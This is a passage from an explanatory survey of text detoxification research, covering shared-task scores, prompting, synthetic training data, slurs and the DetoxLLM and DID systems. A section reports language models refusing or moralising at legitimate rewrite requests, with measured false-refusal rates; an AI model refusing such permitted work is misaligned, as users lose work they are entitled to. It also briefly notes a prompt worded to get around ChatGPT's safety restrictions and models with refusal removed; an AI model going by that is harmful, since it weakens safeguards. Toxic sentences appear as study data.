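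The typical error in Hinglish was to remove one insult but miss another in the same sentence, which happened in 6.7% of the rewrites. The organisers' list of offensive terms had only 209 entries for Hinglish, compared with 3,390 for English.

Dang and D'Elia also compared groups of languages statistically. A language's resource level, roughly how much text and software exists for it, accounted for two thirds of the variation in their scores. Language family accounted for 59%, but the two are difficult to separate with only 15 languages.

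### Carrying detoxification into a new language

Cross-lingual transfer means using training pairs in one language to detoxify text in another. The backtranslation baseline does this by translating the message into English, rewriting it with the BART model trained on ParaDetox, and translating it back. It did badly in both years. In 2024, human judges gave it 0.726 in English, where it needs no translation, but only 0.343 in German and 0.226 in Ukrainian. The rewriting model is the same in each case, so translation probably causes most of the difference. In German in 2025, the baseline removed toxicity well but often lost the meaning, and the judge gave it 0.975 for the first and only 0.558 for the second.

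A better translation pipeline may perform better. ZhongyuLuo's 2024 entry also went through English for most languages, and human judges rated it best in Amharic, at 0.724. But the same entry scored 0.009 in German, which looks more like a technical fault than a weakness of the method.

Another approach is to fine-tune one multilingual model on pairs in several languages and then use it in languages without training pairs. SmurfCat's mT0 model had no training pairs in the six new languages, but averaged 0.572 across them, compared with 0.342 for backtranslation. It did best in French (0.760) and Italian (0.746), and the organisers suggest that its Spanish training pairs helped it in Italian. It scored below the delete baseline in Hebrew (0.415) and Hinglish (0.351).

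GemDetox translated the training pairs instead of the messages. A bad translation then spoils one training example among thousands, whereas in backtranslation it spoils the answer a user sees. The model also learns to write directly in the target language. This is probably one reason GemDetox had the best automatic score in five of the six new languages.

### Tatar

The exception was Tatar, where GemDetox scored 0.556, below the delete baseline's 0.573. The Toxinators 2000, listed in the rankings as jellyproll, won with 0.617 by combining the mT0 model with replacements for particular toxic words. The LLM judge also ranked this entry first, so its lead was not specific to the automatic score.

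Word replacement suits this test set. The organisers had an unusually large Tatar word list, with 15,600 entries, partly because they could translate the Russian list. They had also used lists of toxic words to find some of the test sentences, so those sentences were bound to contain listed words. A model that knows little Tatar also does less damage if it changes only a word or two. The same team used word replacement in Hinglish and Japanese too, and beat the mT0 baseline in both.

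In 2026 Alimova and colleagues raised the Tatar score to 0.695 with Tatoxa (*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*). They fine-tuned a translation model on Tatar and Russian sentences and used it to translate the Russian training pairs. They then split the translated pairs into three parts and trained three sets of LoRA adapters for mT0-XL, each time leaving out a different part to check the result. Each version generates 60 of the system's 180 candidates.

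Results on the 2025 test set show where the improvement came from:

| System | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| Tatoxa | 0.982 | 0.859 | 0.811 | 0.695 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.805 | 0.636 |
| mT0 with word deletion | 0.843 | 0.873 | 0.820 | 0.616 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 0.904 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.562 |

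Tatoxa scores slightly lower than mT0 and word deletion on similarity and fluency, but much higher on non-toxicity. Part of that lead may come from choosing candidates with the same kind of classifier that is used to score them. Alimova and colleagues didn't have people compare the systems' rewrites, so it's unclear how much of the improvement a Tatar reader would notice.

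## How well do prompted language models detoxify, and when do they refuse?

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.06 of Tatoxa's score in Tatar without fine-tuning. Prompting is the quickest way to build a detoxification system, but a prompted model may change too much of the text or refuse to process it.

### Writing the prompt

The simplest prompt is an instruction followed by the toxic text. For example:

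> Rewrite this text so that it is no longer toxic. Keep the meaning and return only the new text: "your types of examples are idiotic"

The developer can add worked examples to the prompt, usually three to ten toxic sentences with their rewrites. These show the model how much to change, which is hard to explain in an instruction. Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek measured their effect on GPT-3.5 with 500 English sentences in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (2024). With an instruction alone, a classifier rated 99.2% of the rewrites non-toxic, and their average similarity to the originals was 73.9 out of 100. With examples, the model edited more lightly: the non-toxic share fell to 96.6% and similarity rose to 77.2.

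Step-by-step prompting, as in GemDetox, has the model analyse the sentence before rewriting it, but this raised GemDetox's joint score by only 0.007.

The developer can also generate several rewrites and have a program choose one. Suppose the candidates are "your examples are bad", "please choose better examples" and "your examples are very interesting". A toxicity classifier would accept all three, so the choice depends on how the program measures meaning, and cosine similarity can miss a reversed opinion like the one in the third. Wang uses separate critics, each evaluating only one quality.

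In some earlier work, "prompt" meant a trained sequence of vectors, as in the ruGPT3 baseline of RUSSE-2022. *You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) trained such a prompt on 9,551 ParaDetox pairs, and the average toxicity of the test sentences fell from 0.775 to 0.213. Because this method needs training pairs, it is closer to fine-tuning than to writing an instruction.

### Prompted models against a fine-tuned one

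Mukherjee and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought the largest gains and made most of the open models they tested comparable to prompted GPT-3.5. Their overall score averaged non-toxicity, similarity and word overlap with the original. In English, Llama 3 8B scored 52.2 when prompted with examples and 73.0 after fine-tuning on 400 pairs, while GPT-3.5 prompted with examples scored 70.8. In Hindi, the fine-tuned Llama scored 66.1 and GPT-3.5 scored 66.6.

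The 2025 shared task compared more systems. Dementieva and colleagues gave several OpenAI models the same basic instruction, without examples, and compared them with SmurfCat's mT0 model, which had been trained on pairs in nine of the 15 languages. The table also includes five teams that relied on prompting. The GPT-4o scores come from *Team Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Nuthakki, Teja and Mishra, 2025).

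| System | Method | Nine languages, automatic J | Six new languages, automatic J | Nine languages, LLM judge | Six new languages, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0 | Fine-tuned | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.768 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4 | Instruction | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.715 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction | 0.560 | 0.535 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| o3-mini | Instruction | 0.562 | 0.484 | 0.676 | 0.559 |
| humairafaridq | GPT-4o mini, three examples | 0.636 | 0.578 | 0.768 | 0.718 |
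| Team Detox | GPT-4o mini, examples and masked text | 0.611 | 0.595 | 0.722 | 0.704 |
| d1n910 | DeepSeek-R1, step by step | 0.604 | 0.575 | 0.742 | 0.674 |
| Jiaozipi | Several models, best candidate | 0.656 | 0.607 | 0.768 | 0.688 |
| MetaDetox | DeepSeek, examples, step by step, best candidate | 0.685 | 0.609 | 0.812 | 0.691 |

On the automatic score, mT0 beat GPT-4 in eight of the nine languages for which it had training pairs, all except Spanish. In the six new languages the two were almost level, with GPT-4 ahead in Japanese, Hebrew and French, and mT0 ahead in Tatar, Hinglish and, by a very small margin, Italian. mT0's advantage therefore seems to come largely from training on pairs in the language. The GPT-4 version was also two years old at the time, although newer OpenAI models scored lower with the same instruction.

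Only MetaDetox and Jiaozipi beat GPT-4's automatic score in both groups of languages, and both chose among several candidate rewrites. MetaDetox used DeepSeek to generate candidates in different styles, then ranked them by similarity and toxicity. Jiaozipi used DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Ranking candidates this way favours those with high automatic scores, but MetaDetox also came first with the LLM judge in the nine languages. Generating more candidates doesn't always help. SomethingAwful, the 2024 winner, chose the best of five rewrites by Llama 3.1 using a measure of overlapping wording, and scored only 0.549 and 0.511.

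Team Detox gave GPT-4o mini both the original sentence and a copy with the listed toxic words masked. This system beat GPT-4 only in the new languages, and that lead came from Hinglish, where it scored 0.470 against GPT-4's 0.333. In English, it scored 0.583 against GPT-4's 0.708.

The LLM judge rated simple prompting more favourably. With three examples in each language, GPT-4o mini equalled mT0 in the nine languages and clearly beat it in the other six. The organisers concluded from the automatic scores that prompting alone "appears insufficient", which is fair for a bare instruction but not for a prompt with good examples.

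*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that a capable enough model can detoxify text directly, without specialised models. But its aim is to clean up training data for other models, where a small change of meaning matters less than in a message sent under someone's name.

Results from 2026 are also inconclusive. On the 701 new Tatar pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.653, compared with 0.642 for an mT0 system combined with word deletion. Most of the other commercial models removed toxicity well but changed the text too much, and Alimova and colleagues concluded that such models still don't detoxify text effectively. These results may partly reflect the automatic score, which penalises free paraphrases even when they keep the meaning.

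### How the rewrites go wrong

Models sometimes add information that the original text did not contain. In *AraDetox*, Gemini and GPT models rewrote posts in Modern Standard Arabic and three groups of dialects. Gemini added information in 12% to 18% of its rewrites, depending on the variety. GPT did so in 13% of its rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic and about 24% of those in the dialects. *AraDetox* suggests that these additions mostly supplement the message, because ratings for meaning stayed around 90%. An added claim could still embarrass the post's author.

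Other rewrites replace the original message. In a Russian example from *SynthDetoxM*, "I'm a man and you're shit" became "I'm a man, and you're wrong", which turns an insult into a claim that the other person is mistaken. A Spanish obscenity, roughly "up yours", became a wish that the readers have very bad luck, which keeps the ill will but isn't something anyone would say.

Models also often soften text too much. Nuthakki and colleagues noticed that rewrites of highly toxic sentences sometimes became vague or overly neutral. A model may also answer the writer with advice instead of rewriting the insult, as GPT-4o did in the Hebrew example about economics. The Hebrew team had tried to prevent this by including examples of unwanted advice in the prompt. It also warned the human correctors about missing content, new information, imprecise synonyms and leftover toxicity.

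### Why models refuse

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. A model trained this way may refuse a prompt that contains a slur, even when asked to remove it. In 2024 tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct produced no usable detoxified text. A typical answer began, "I cannot detoxify a sentence that contains sexual content."

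The most detailed measurements come from Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*. They call a refusal false if the instruction was legitimate, however toxic the text. For a model M and an input x, which contains both the instruction and the text, the set of false refusals is

F = {x : g(x) = 0 and r(M(x)) = 1},

where g(x) is 0 for a legitimate instruction and r is 1 for a refusal. They also count partial refusals, in which the model rewrites the text but adds a warning or moral advice. Their rates therefore include some answers that contain a usable rewrite.

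They gave nine models a one-sentence instruction to detoxify texts from three English datasets. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%:

- On ParaDetox, Mixtral had the lowest rate (3.7%) and Gemma 3 27B the highest (20.1%).
- On a collection of offensive and hateful tweets, rates ran from 2.7% for Qwen 3 30B to 16.9% for Mistral.
- On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset with many names of social groups, GPT-3.5 refused 19.4% of the texts, Mistral 26.4% and Mixtral 32.5%.

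Mixtral's refusal rate depended heavily on the text. It refused fewer ParaDetox sentences than any other model, but it refused almost a third of the HateXplain texts.

The refused texts were generally more toxic than average, according to a classifier. Swear words seemed to matter less, and only about 20% of the refused HateXplain texts contained one. Sentence length and grammatical complexity made little difference, but topic did matter. Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the refusals by its share of the data, so a ratio above 1 means that models refused texts in that category disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideologies, but 0.81 for gender and sex.

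Refusal rates varied even more between languages. Gemma 2 9B refused over 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The texts came from different datasets, so language may not be the only cause. Im and colleagues suspect that the rates for Chinese were low because the models often fail to recognise toxic Chinese, not because they understand the task better.

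These figures are approximate because another language model, Phi-4, identified the refusals. In a check of 200 outputs, it agreed with each of two human annotators about 84% of the time. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

The share of texts left without a rewrite can be higher still when every text is hateful. In *LLM in the Loop*, GPT-4o mini initially produced no rewrite for 4,103 of 11,905 hate speech texts (34%). With a second, more detailed prompt, it rewrote 474 of them. *LLM in the Loop* dropped the other 3,629, suggesting that they might be meaningless or impossible to detoxify.

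That explanation is plausible for some of them, since crowd workers also failed to rewrite many sentences. The definition of a false refusal is also flawed, because it includes refusals to rewrite texts that nobody could rewrite faithfully. The ParaDetox rates are better evidence of needless refusal, because people had already rewritten those sentences.

### How scores treat refusals

A polite refusal contains no insults, so a toxicity classifier would count it as a success. Its joint score would be low, though, because its meaning is far from the original's. A refusal with hypothetical scores of 1 for non-toxicity, 0.25 for similarity and 0.8 for fluency would get a joint score of 0.20. Unchanged insults averaged 0.475 in the nine older languages in 2025, so a developer could raise a system's score by replacing every refusal with the original insult.

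A model that often refuses can also get the same average joint score as one that paraphrases too freely. Refusals may partly explain GPT-4o's low scores in the shared task. In a small trial for *LLM in the Loop*, GPT-4o refused to rewrite 6 of 20 ParaDetox sentences, and GPT-4o mini refused 4.

Researchers outside detoxification sometimes exclude refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models edited posts on contested topics. Another model checked each answer twice, and the researchers excluded any answer that either check marked as a refusal. They kept moralising answers that could have been posts, which Im and colleagues might count as partial refusals. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring how editing changes opinions, but in a detoxification test it would inflate the score of a model that declines the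 hardest texts. Researchers should therefore report the refusal rate beside the score.

Some researchers have avoided the problem by using models from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse.

### Language models as writers of training pairs

A developer can also use prompted models to write training pairs and discard their refusals and bad rewrites before training another model. *SynthDetoxM* contains 16,000 pairs made this way, 4,000 each in German, French, Spanish and Russian. The toxic sentences come from existing datasets, with long texts split up, and include only those in which the Perspective API found toxic wording.

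Nine open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral, rewrote the sentences. The prompt, adapted from an earlier system, DetoxLLM, included examples of good rewrites. French had no suitable pairs of toxic and rewritten sentences, so people wrote ten.

The creators then filtered the results in three steps:

1. A classifier trained on artificial refusals removed answers in which a model had declined the task.
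2. A program discarded a sentence as non-detoxifiable if rewriting it had changed its toxicity score too little.
3. The program multiplied non-toxicity by similarity for each remaining rewrite and kept the best.

The product in the last step is low both for copies of the input, which score low on non-toxicity, and for refusals that the classifier missed, which score low on similarity. Filtering also helped with stranger errors, such as the Chinese text that Qwen occasionally inserted into its answers, though Qwen produced more of the accepted rewrites than any other model.

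To test the pairs, the creators fine-tuned mT0-XL on them and compared it with the same model trained on 400 human-written pairs per language. They used the 2024 joint score:

| System | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, prompted with ten examples | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.428 |
| mT0-XL, 400 human-written pairs per language | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
| mT0-XL, 400 synthetic pairs per language | 0.460 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
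| mT0-XL, all synthetic pairs | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.546 |

With equal numbers of pairs, synthetic data was clearly better than human-written data only in Spanish. Another table in the paper gives lower scores for the model trained on human-written pairs, such as 0.383 in German, which would make the synthetic data's advantage larger. The benefit of more pairs is clearer, since the full synthetic set gave the best result in every language. The fine-tuned model also outperformed Qwen, one of the models that wrote its training data. Selecting the best of several models' rewrites probably helped.

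GPT-4o preferred the rewrites of the model trained on the full synthetic set in 59% of comparisons, and those of the model trained on human-written pairs in 19%. It may have favoured a style close to its own. But training on synthetic data also gave a joint score at least as high, even though that score compares outputs with human references, which should favour the model trained on human-written pairs.

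*LLM in the Loop* compares two BART models, one trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites of the ParaDetox sentences and the other on human rewrites. The first was more fluent (0.91 against 0.71) and slightly less toxic, but its outputs were less similar to the originals (0.70 against 0.85), a loss that a single score can hide. BART had apparently picked up GPT-4o mini's tendency to rewrite freely.

More synthetic data doesn't always help, either. In *nikita.sushko at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, Voronin, Moskovsky and Sushko (2025) repeated the *SynthDetoxM* method with newer models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and collected 33,528 pairs. The rewrites in Hebrew, Ukrainian and Tatar were so poor that they kept only a few. They then trained SmurfCat's mT0 model further on a mixture of these pairs, *SynthDetoxM* and human-written data. The model's automatic score fell from 0.675 to 0.628 in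 the nine older languages and from 0.572 to 0.512 in the new ones. Voronin and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data undid some of what the model had learned from SmurfCat's preference training.

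## When does the meaning survive a rewrite, and when can it not?

A rewrite can keep every fact in a message and still lose the writer's anger or contempt. Whether it has kept the meaning depends on whether those attitudes are part of the meaning, a question linguists and philosophers have studied in work on swear words and slurs.

### Facts and feelings

Linguists separate descriptive meaning, which concerns how the world is, from expressive meaning, which shows the speaker's feelings or attitude. "Horse" and "nag" can refer to the same animal, and "alcohol" and "booze" to the same drink. But as LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning* explains, each word conveys a different degree of respect, approval or formality.

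Some words mainly express a feeling. Potts, in *The expressive dimension*, discusses "damn" and "bastard", which affect a conversation immediately and can change how people hear what follows. Yet speakers find it hard to say what these words mean. Mildenberger, in *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, compares "John is a damn bad lawyer" with "John is a very bad lawyer." The second sentence is similarly critical of John, but it doesn't fully capture "damn".

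If Potts is right, a polite rewrite can keep the descriptive meaning of an outburst and some of the feeling, but it can't be a perfect paraphrase. This difficulty may not be unique to expressive words. *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) points out that people also struggle to paraphrase "the", "but" and "however".

Replacing a slur with a neutral term may change whom the sentence is about, as well as the attitude it expresses. Many philosophers have assumed that a slur has a neutral counterpart that refers to the same group, so the replacement would change only the attitude. Foster disagrees in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, and compares the two terms to "chick flick" and "romantic comedy", which people apply to overlapping but not identical sets of films.

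Philosophers also disagree about why slurs offend. Stojnic and Lepore (2026) say that most theories try to explain the offence through a slur's meaning, and they reject the existing accounts. Jeshion (2026), replying to them, says they divide these accounts into content views, on which a slur conveys a derogatory message, and non-content views, which explain the offence in some other way. On a content view, a rewrite that removes the contempt removes part of what the sentence communicates, whereas on a non-content view a neutral word might leave the message intact.

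Whether a rewrite offends anyone is also an imperfect test of whether it still expresses contempt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language*, a slur can degrade a group even when nobody present takes offence.

### What the offensive word contributes

These distinctions help to explain why some toxic sentences are much easier to rewrite than others. The examples below come from Logacheva and colleagues:

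| What the offensive word does | Original | Accepted rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Adds heat | "what exactly is your f\*cking problem here?" | "What exactly is your problem here?" |
| Expresses a judgment | "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" | "Some people no longer believe in national sovereignty" |
| Makes up the whole message | "xman is either an idiot or a psychopath or maybe both" | None |

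Deleting the swear word from the first sentence makes it calmer but leaves the question intact. In the second, the writer uses "idiots" to criticize these people. The accepted rewrite could have come from someone who agrees with them, whereas "some misguided people" would have kept the criticism. The third sentence consists entirely of insults, and a polite rewrite such as "I don't trust xman" would add a claim the writer didn't make.

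A list of offensive words can't separate these cases, because the same word can have different functions in different sentences. In "he hasn t done sh\*t for palestine", the swear word means "anything". The delete baseline removed it and produced "he hasn t done for palestine", while BART, trained on ParaDetox, correctly produced "He hasn't done anything for palestine."

The crowd workers who checked the rewrites seem to have cared mainly about descriptive meaning. One writer complained, with swearing and five punctuation marks, that a computer and a phone had broken. Three rewrites of this complaint passed the meaning check. One ends with "So disappointed!", another ends with "what is this?", and the third reports that both devices are broken without expressing any emotion.

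### Is lost anger lost meaning?

Even careful human rewrites usually change the tone. After a linguist had rewritten 600 French sentences for the 2025 shared task, a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, compared each rewrite with its original. Dementieva and colleagues report its verdicts:

| Verdict | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Same content | 10.8% |
| Slight change in tone | 61.6% |
| Reduced emotional intensity | 24.3% |
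| Content not fully preserved | 3.0% |
| Content not preserved | 0.3% |

By this count, only 3.3% of the rewrites lost content, but 85.9% changed in tone or intensity. The scale weights tone less than content, so a rewrite that removes all the anger from a complaint gets a better grade than one that omits a small detail.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, argue that anger is part of the meaning. In their example, a customer complains about a slow delivery, using words such as "trash" or "idiot". A keyword filter would block the complaint. A very polite rewrite would pass the filter, but it would mislead the customer service agent about how the customer feels. Their dataset, ToxiRewriteCN, therefore contains 1,556 toxic Chinese texts with rewrites that are still angry but no longer abusive.

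Annotators also compared two rewrites of each of 100 texts, one that kept the tone and one that was overly polite. They had to choose the version that better preserved the writer's intent, and in 79 cases they chose the one that kept the tone. This is limited evidence for keeping the tone, because the person receiving the message might have preferred the polite version.

Language models find it difficult to keep the anger while removing the abuse. Wang and colleagues gave this task to 17 models and used a classifier to sort the rewrites by tone. These are some of the results:

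| Model | Still toxic | Intended tone | Too polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 67.2% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 57.8% | 21.3% |
| o1 | 38.5% | 56.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 43.4% | 21.5% |

GPT-4o did best of the 17 models, but it missed the intended tone in a third of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o1 were rarely too polite, but the classifier rated more than a third of their rewrites as toxic. Some of those rewrites may have been acceptable, since a classifier can mistake strong emotion for abuse. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

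The Arabic rewrites in *AraDetox* also lost some of the original posts' negative tone, although GPT-5 and Gemini had instructions to preserve it. Three sentiment classifiers rated 72% to 75% of the original posts as negative, compared with 49% to 60% of the rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic and 65% to 74% of those in dialect. Dialect may convey emotion better than the formal standard language, or the classifiers may score dialect differently.

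Human annotators still judged that about 90% of these rewrites kept the meaning, so they evidently didn't count most of the softening as a loss of meaning. But *AraDetox* warns that detoxification can weaken a speaker's stance and make legitimate political expression too tame.

Hallinan and colleagues and Bhan and colleagues instead require a system to preserve only the non-toxic meaning, so a rewrite is supposed to remove toxic meaning such as the writer's contempt. But as Bhan and colleagues acknowledge, the system must then separate the toxic meaning from the rest, which is hard when one word carries both. In the sentence about national sovereignty, "idiots" expresses contempt and also implies that these people are wrong.

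A message that is pure abuse has no non-toxic meaning to preserve, so under this definition any harmless sentence would, oddly, count as a faithful rewrite of it.

A rewrite can keep anger about something while removing contempt for someone. A customer can be furious about a late parcel without calling anyone an idiot, and the company needs to know about the anger, so a rewrite that removes it loses meaning it should keep. Removing the contempt also loses meaning, and the writer may object, but this is a loss that detoxification intends.

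People can keep the anger when they try to do so in rewriting toxic text. In an Italian example from De Ruvo and colleagues, a writer obscenely tells someone to stop being a nuisance, to organise the information the writer has added, and to get lost. The rewrite removes the obscenities but still begins with "Don't annoy me" and ends with "get out of my face".

### Messages that people could not rewrite

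Workers who clicked "I can't rewrite the text" for ParaDetox could also say that the text was meaningless, that it wasn't offensive, or that removing the offence would change its meaning, or they could enter another reason. A collection of about 12,000 rejected samples on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes fuller definitions. The third reason covers sarcasm, passive aggression and other cases in which the insult is part of the message.

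Logacheva and colleagues print examples of each:

| Reason | Rejected sentences |
|---|---|
| Unclear | "some stinks cannot be unstunk"; "justin and his rat pack have an agenda" |
| Toxic content | "we are country of losers and abusers"; "as anyone with half a brain would do" |
| Not toxic | "this idea seems to be a rather ignorant one"; "blaming everyone else for the hole that you dug is pathetic" |

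Only sentences whose content is itself toxic are non-detoxifiable in the strict sense. Workers produced no acceptable rewrite for 56% of the Jigsaw sentences, 34% of those from Twitter and 29% of those from Reddit. These published totals give only a rough idea of how common strictly non-detoxifiable sentences are, because they combine all the reasons for failure, including rewrites that didn't pass the checks.

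Workers may also have disagreed about which sentences they could rewrite. The Hugging Face collection is larger than the 8,390 sentences that ended up without a rewrite, so it must contain repeated sentences or some that one worker rejected and another rewrote.

In other languages, the share of rejected texts varied even more:

| Texts | Who decided | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| French sentences from Reddit | Llama 3.1 70B | 28% |
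| French comments from Jigsaw | Llama 3.1 70B | 32% |
| Chinese posts and dialogues (ToxiRewriteCN) | Three annotators | 56% as too toxic, 14% as not toxic |
| Japanese forum posts | One doctoral student | 83% |

For French, Llama screened the sentences before the linguist saw them. Dementieva and colleagues report that it rejected about half of the Reddit sentences that the Perspective API scored at 75 or more out of 100 for toxicity, but only 22% of those that scored between 50 and 75. Highly toxic sentences may well be harder to rewrite, because more of them consist entirely of abuse. But Llama may also have rejected some sentences because they were very offensive, not because they were hard to rewrite. A sentence with several obscenities can be easy to rewrite if they only add emphasis.

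The Japanese student went through 3,488 sentences to get 600 pairs. Most of the others were toxic from beginning to end, and some weren't toxic at all. Dementieva and colleagues attribute this to the source, a long-running forum where everyone posts anonymously.

The Chinese figure is surprising because the researchers had already removed hate speech and personal attacks, then checked the remaining 5,132 texts by hand and found them suitable for rewriting. Yet when annotators corrected a language model's drafts, they discarded 2,856 of those texts as too toxic. Apparently, a text can seem detoxifiable at first but not when someone has to approve an actual rewrite.

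Some of the rejected English sentences are fairly easy to rewrite. "As anyone with half a brain would do" could become "as any sensible person would do". The Hugging Face collection also contains "what bs , the trump bump started after the election idiot", which insults someone but also makes a factual claim. "That's wrong, the Trump bump started after the election" would keep the claim and the disagreement.

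Other toxic texts can't be detoxified without losing part of their meaning. De Ruvo and colleagues describe an Italian post in which someone expresses disgust at a woman and her mentality, then tells her to die. A non-toxic rewrite could say that the writer can't stand her, but it couldn't keep the wish that she die.

### DetoxLLM: rewrite, then warn

*DetoxLLM* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) tries to rewrite every toxic text, then warns the user if the meaning seems to have changed. It also explains why the original is toxic.

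The training pairs began as toxic and non-toxic texts from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, and ChatGPT wrote the opposite version of each. Because this meant making some non-toxic texts toxic, the prompt was worded to get around ChatGPT's safety restrictions. Six toxicity classifiers, trained on different datasets, then filtered the pairs. A pair was kept only if at least one classifier labelled the toxic version toxic and all six labelled the other version non-toxic.

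This filter doesn't check whether the two versions mean the same thing. ParaDetox leaves out texts that nobody could rewrite faithfully, but DetoxLLM is deliberately trained on such texts, paired with harmless sentences that mean something else. It can then produce a harmless output for any input, and a separate detector is meant to catch changes of meaning.

ChatGPT also explained in up to three sentences why each text was toxic and labelled whether each pair had the same meaning. Khondaker and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write the explanation before the rewrite, and trained the detector, a version of BERT, on ChatGPT's labels.

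In one example, someone suggests breaking the necks of disabled people. DetoxLLM rewrites this as a recommendation to give people with disabilities support and care, and adds a warning that the meaning may have changed. Without the warning, the rewrite would misrepresent the person's opinion.

Smaller changes in meaning can go unnoticed. In the paper's main example of a successful rewrite, the original text obscenely describes the TSA, the US airport security agency, as thieves. The rewrite describes them as "incredibly frustrating and unprofessional". This removes the accusation of theft, and the system gives no warning that the meaning has changed.

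Khondaker and colleagues tested whether the detector would accept human rewrites from ParaDetox and flag DetoxLLM's own rewrites of sentences that the ParaDetox workers had rejected. It was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for a BERT model trained on ordinary paraphrases.

This test has two weaknesses. As the examples above show, people can rewrite some of the rejected sentences, so a warning isn't always the right answer. The two groups of pairs also come from different sources. Crowd workers usually changed a word or two, while DetoxLLM paraphrases freely, so a detector could do well just by measuring how much the wording changed.

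Human judges gave 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites of detoxifiable texts one of the top two grades out of four, compared with 40.6% for the BART model trained on ParaDetox. The texts came from the same collection as DetoxLLM's training data, which may have helped it.

On platforms that were not in the training data, a classifier labelled 96% of DetoxLLM's rewrites non-toxic, compared with 73% for a Llama 2 model trained on ParaDetox. However, the ParaDetox model's rewrites were much closer to the originals, with an automatic similarity score of 0.85 against 0.58, and had the higher joint score (0.60 against 0.55). Training on pairs that include changed meanings may have made DetoxLLM more likely to change the meaning.

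Annotators also gave 70% of its explanations the top grade for being convincing. Khondaker and colleagues conclude that users would be willing to change their texts, but the annotators were grading explanations of other people's words.

### DID: decide, then rewrite

*To Paraphrase or Not* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents Detoxifiability-Aware Detoxification (DID), a system that first decides whether to rewrite a toxic comment or filter it out. The team tested DID on comments from Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social platform where two of the five authors work.

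DID uses a prompted language model and needs no training pairs. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the comment, along with a label for its type of toxicity, and decides whether it is detoxifiable.
2. If so, the model works out what the comment means, including anything it only implies, and rewrites it.
3. A toxicity classifier checks the rewrite. If it is still too toxic, the model returns to the first step with a record of its earlier reasoning and failed attempts.

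In the first step, the model classifies a comment as non-detoxifiable if it is deeply malicious, if removing its toxicity would also remove its core meaning ("value depletion"), or if it has no real meaning, like spam or gibberish ("semantic vacuity").

Ke and colleagues report two success rates. The paraphrase success rate, P, is the share of detoxifiable comments for which a classifier accepts the system's rewrite. The detoxification success rate, D, covers all comments and also counts as successes those that the system correctly identifies as non-detoxifiable. With DeepSeek-R1 on Xiaohongshu comments, P was 73.0% and D was 92.3%. A plain prompt, which tried to rewrite everything, scored 45.9% on both.

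This looks like a large improvement, but much of it comes from comments that DID filtered out. Suppose a share d of the comments counted as detoxifiable. Even if every decision to filter was correct, D could be no higher than dP + (1 − d), which means that

d ≤ (1 − D) / (1 − P).

For DeepSeek-R1, this gives 0.077 / 0.270, or about 0.285. DID therefore treated at most 28.5% of the comments as detoxifiable and successfully rewrote at most 73% of those, or 21% of the total. The plain prompt successfully rewrote more than twice as many. The last column below repeats this calculation for the other tests, assuming that both rates use the system's final decisions:

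| Test | Plain prompt: comments rewritten | DID: P | DID: D | DID: comments rewritten, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu, DeepSeek-R1 | 45.9% | 73.0% | 92.3% | 21% |
| Xiaohongshu, Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 62.0% | 77.4% | 37% |
| Jigsaw, DeepSeek-R1 | 57.6% | 77.6% | 87.1% | 45% |
| Jigsaw, Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2% | 85.6% | 95.2% | 29% |

The results don't show that the plain prompt changed the meaning of the extra comments it rewrote. If it had, DID could still be an improvement despite rewriting fewer comments. On Xiaohongshu, the average similarity between rewrites and originals was 0.58 for DID with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.59 for the plain prompt, though such scores often miss changes of meaning.

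Ke and colleagues also added DID's parts one at a time, using Llama on Xiaohongshu comments:

| Version | P | D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| With the decision about detoxifiability | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| With the analysis of meaning as well | 58.3% | 74.6% |
| With repeated attempts as well | 62.0% | 77.4% |

Having the system decide whether a text could be detoxified raised D, which measures performance on Ke and colleagues' combined task, by 21.6 percentage points. It raised P, which measures rewriting, by only 1.5. Having the system analyse the meaning before rewriting raised P by 9 points.

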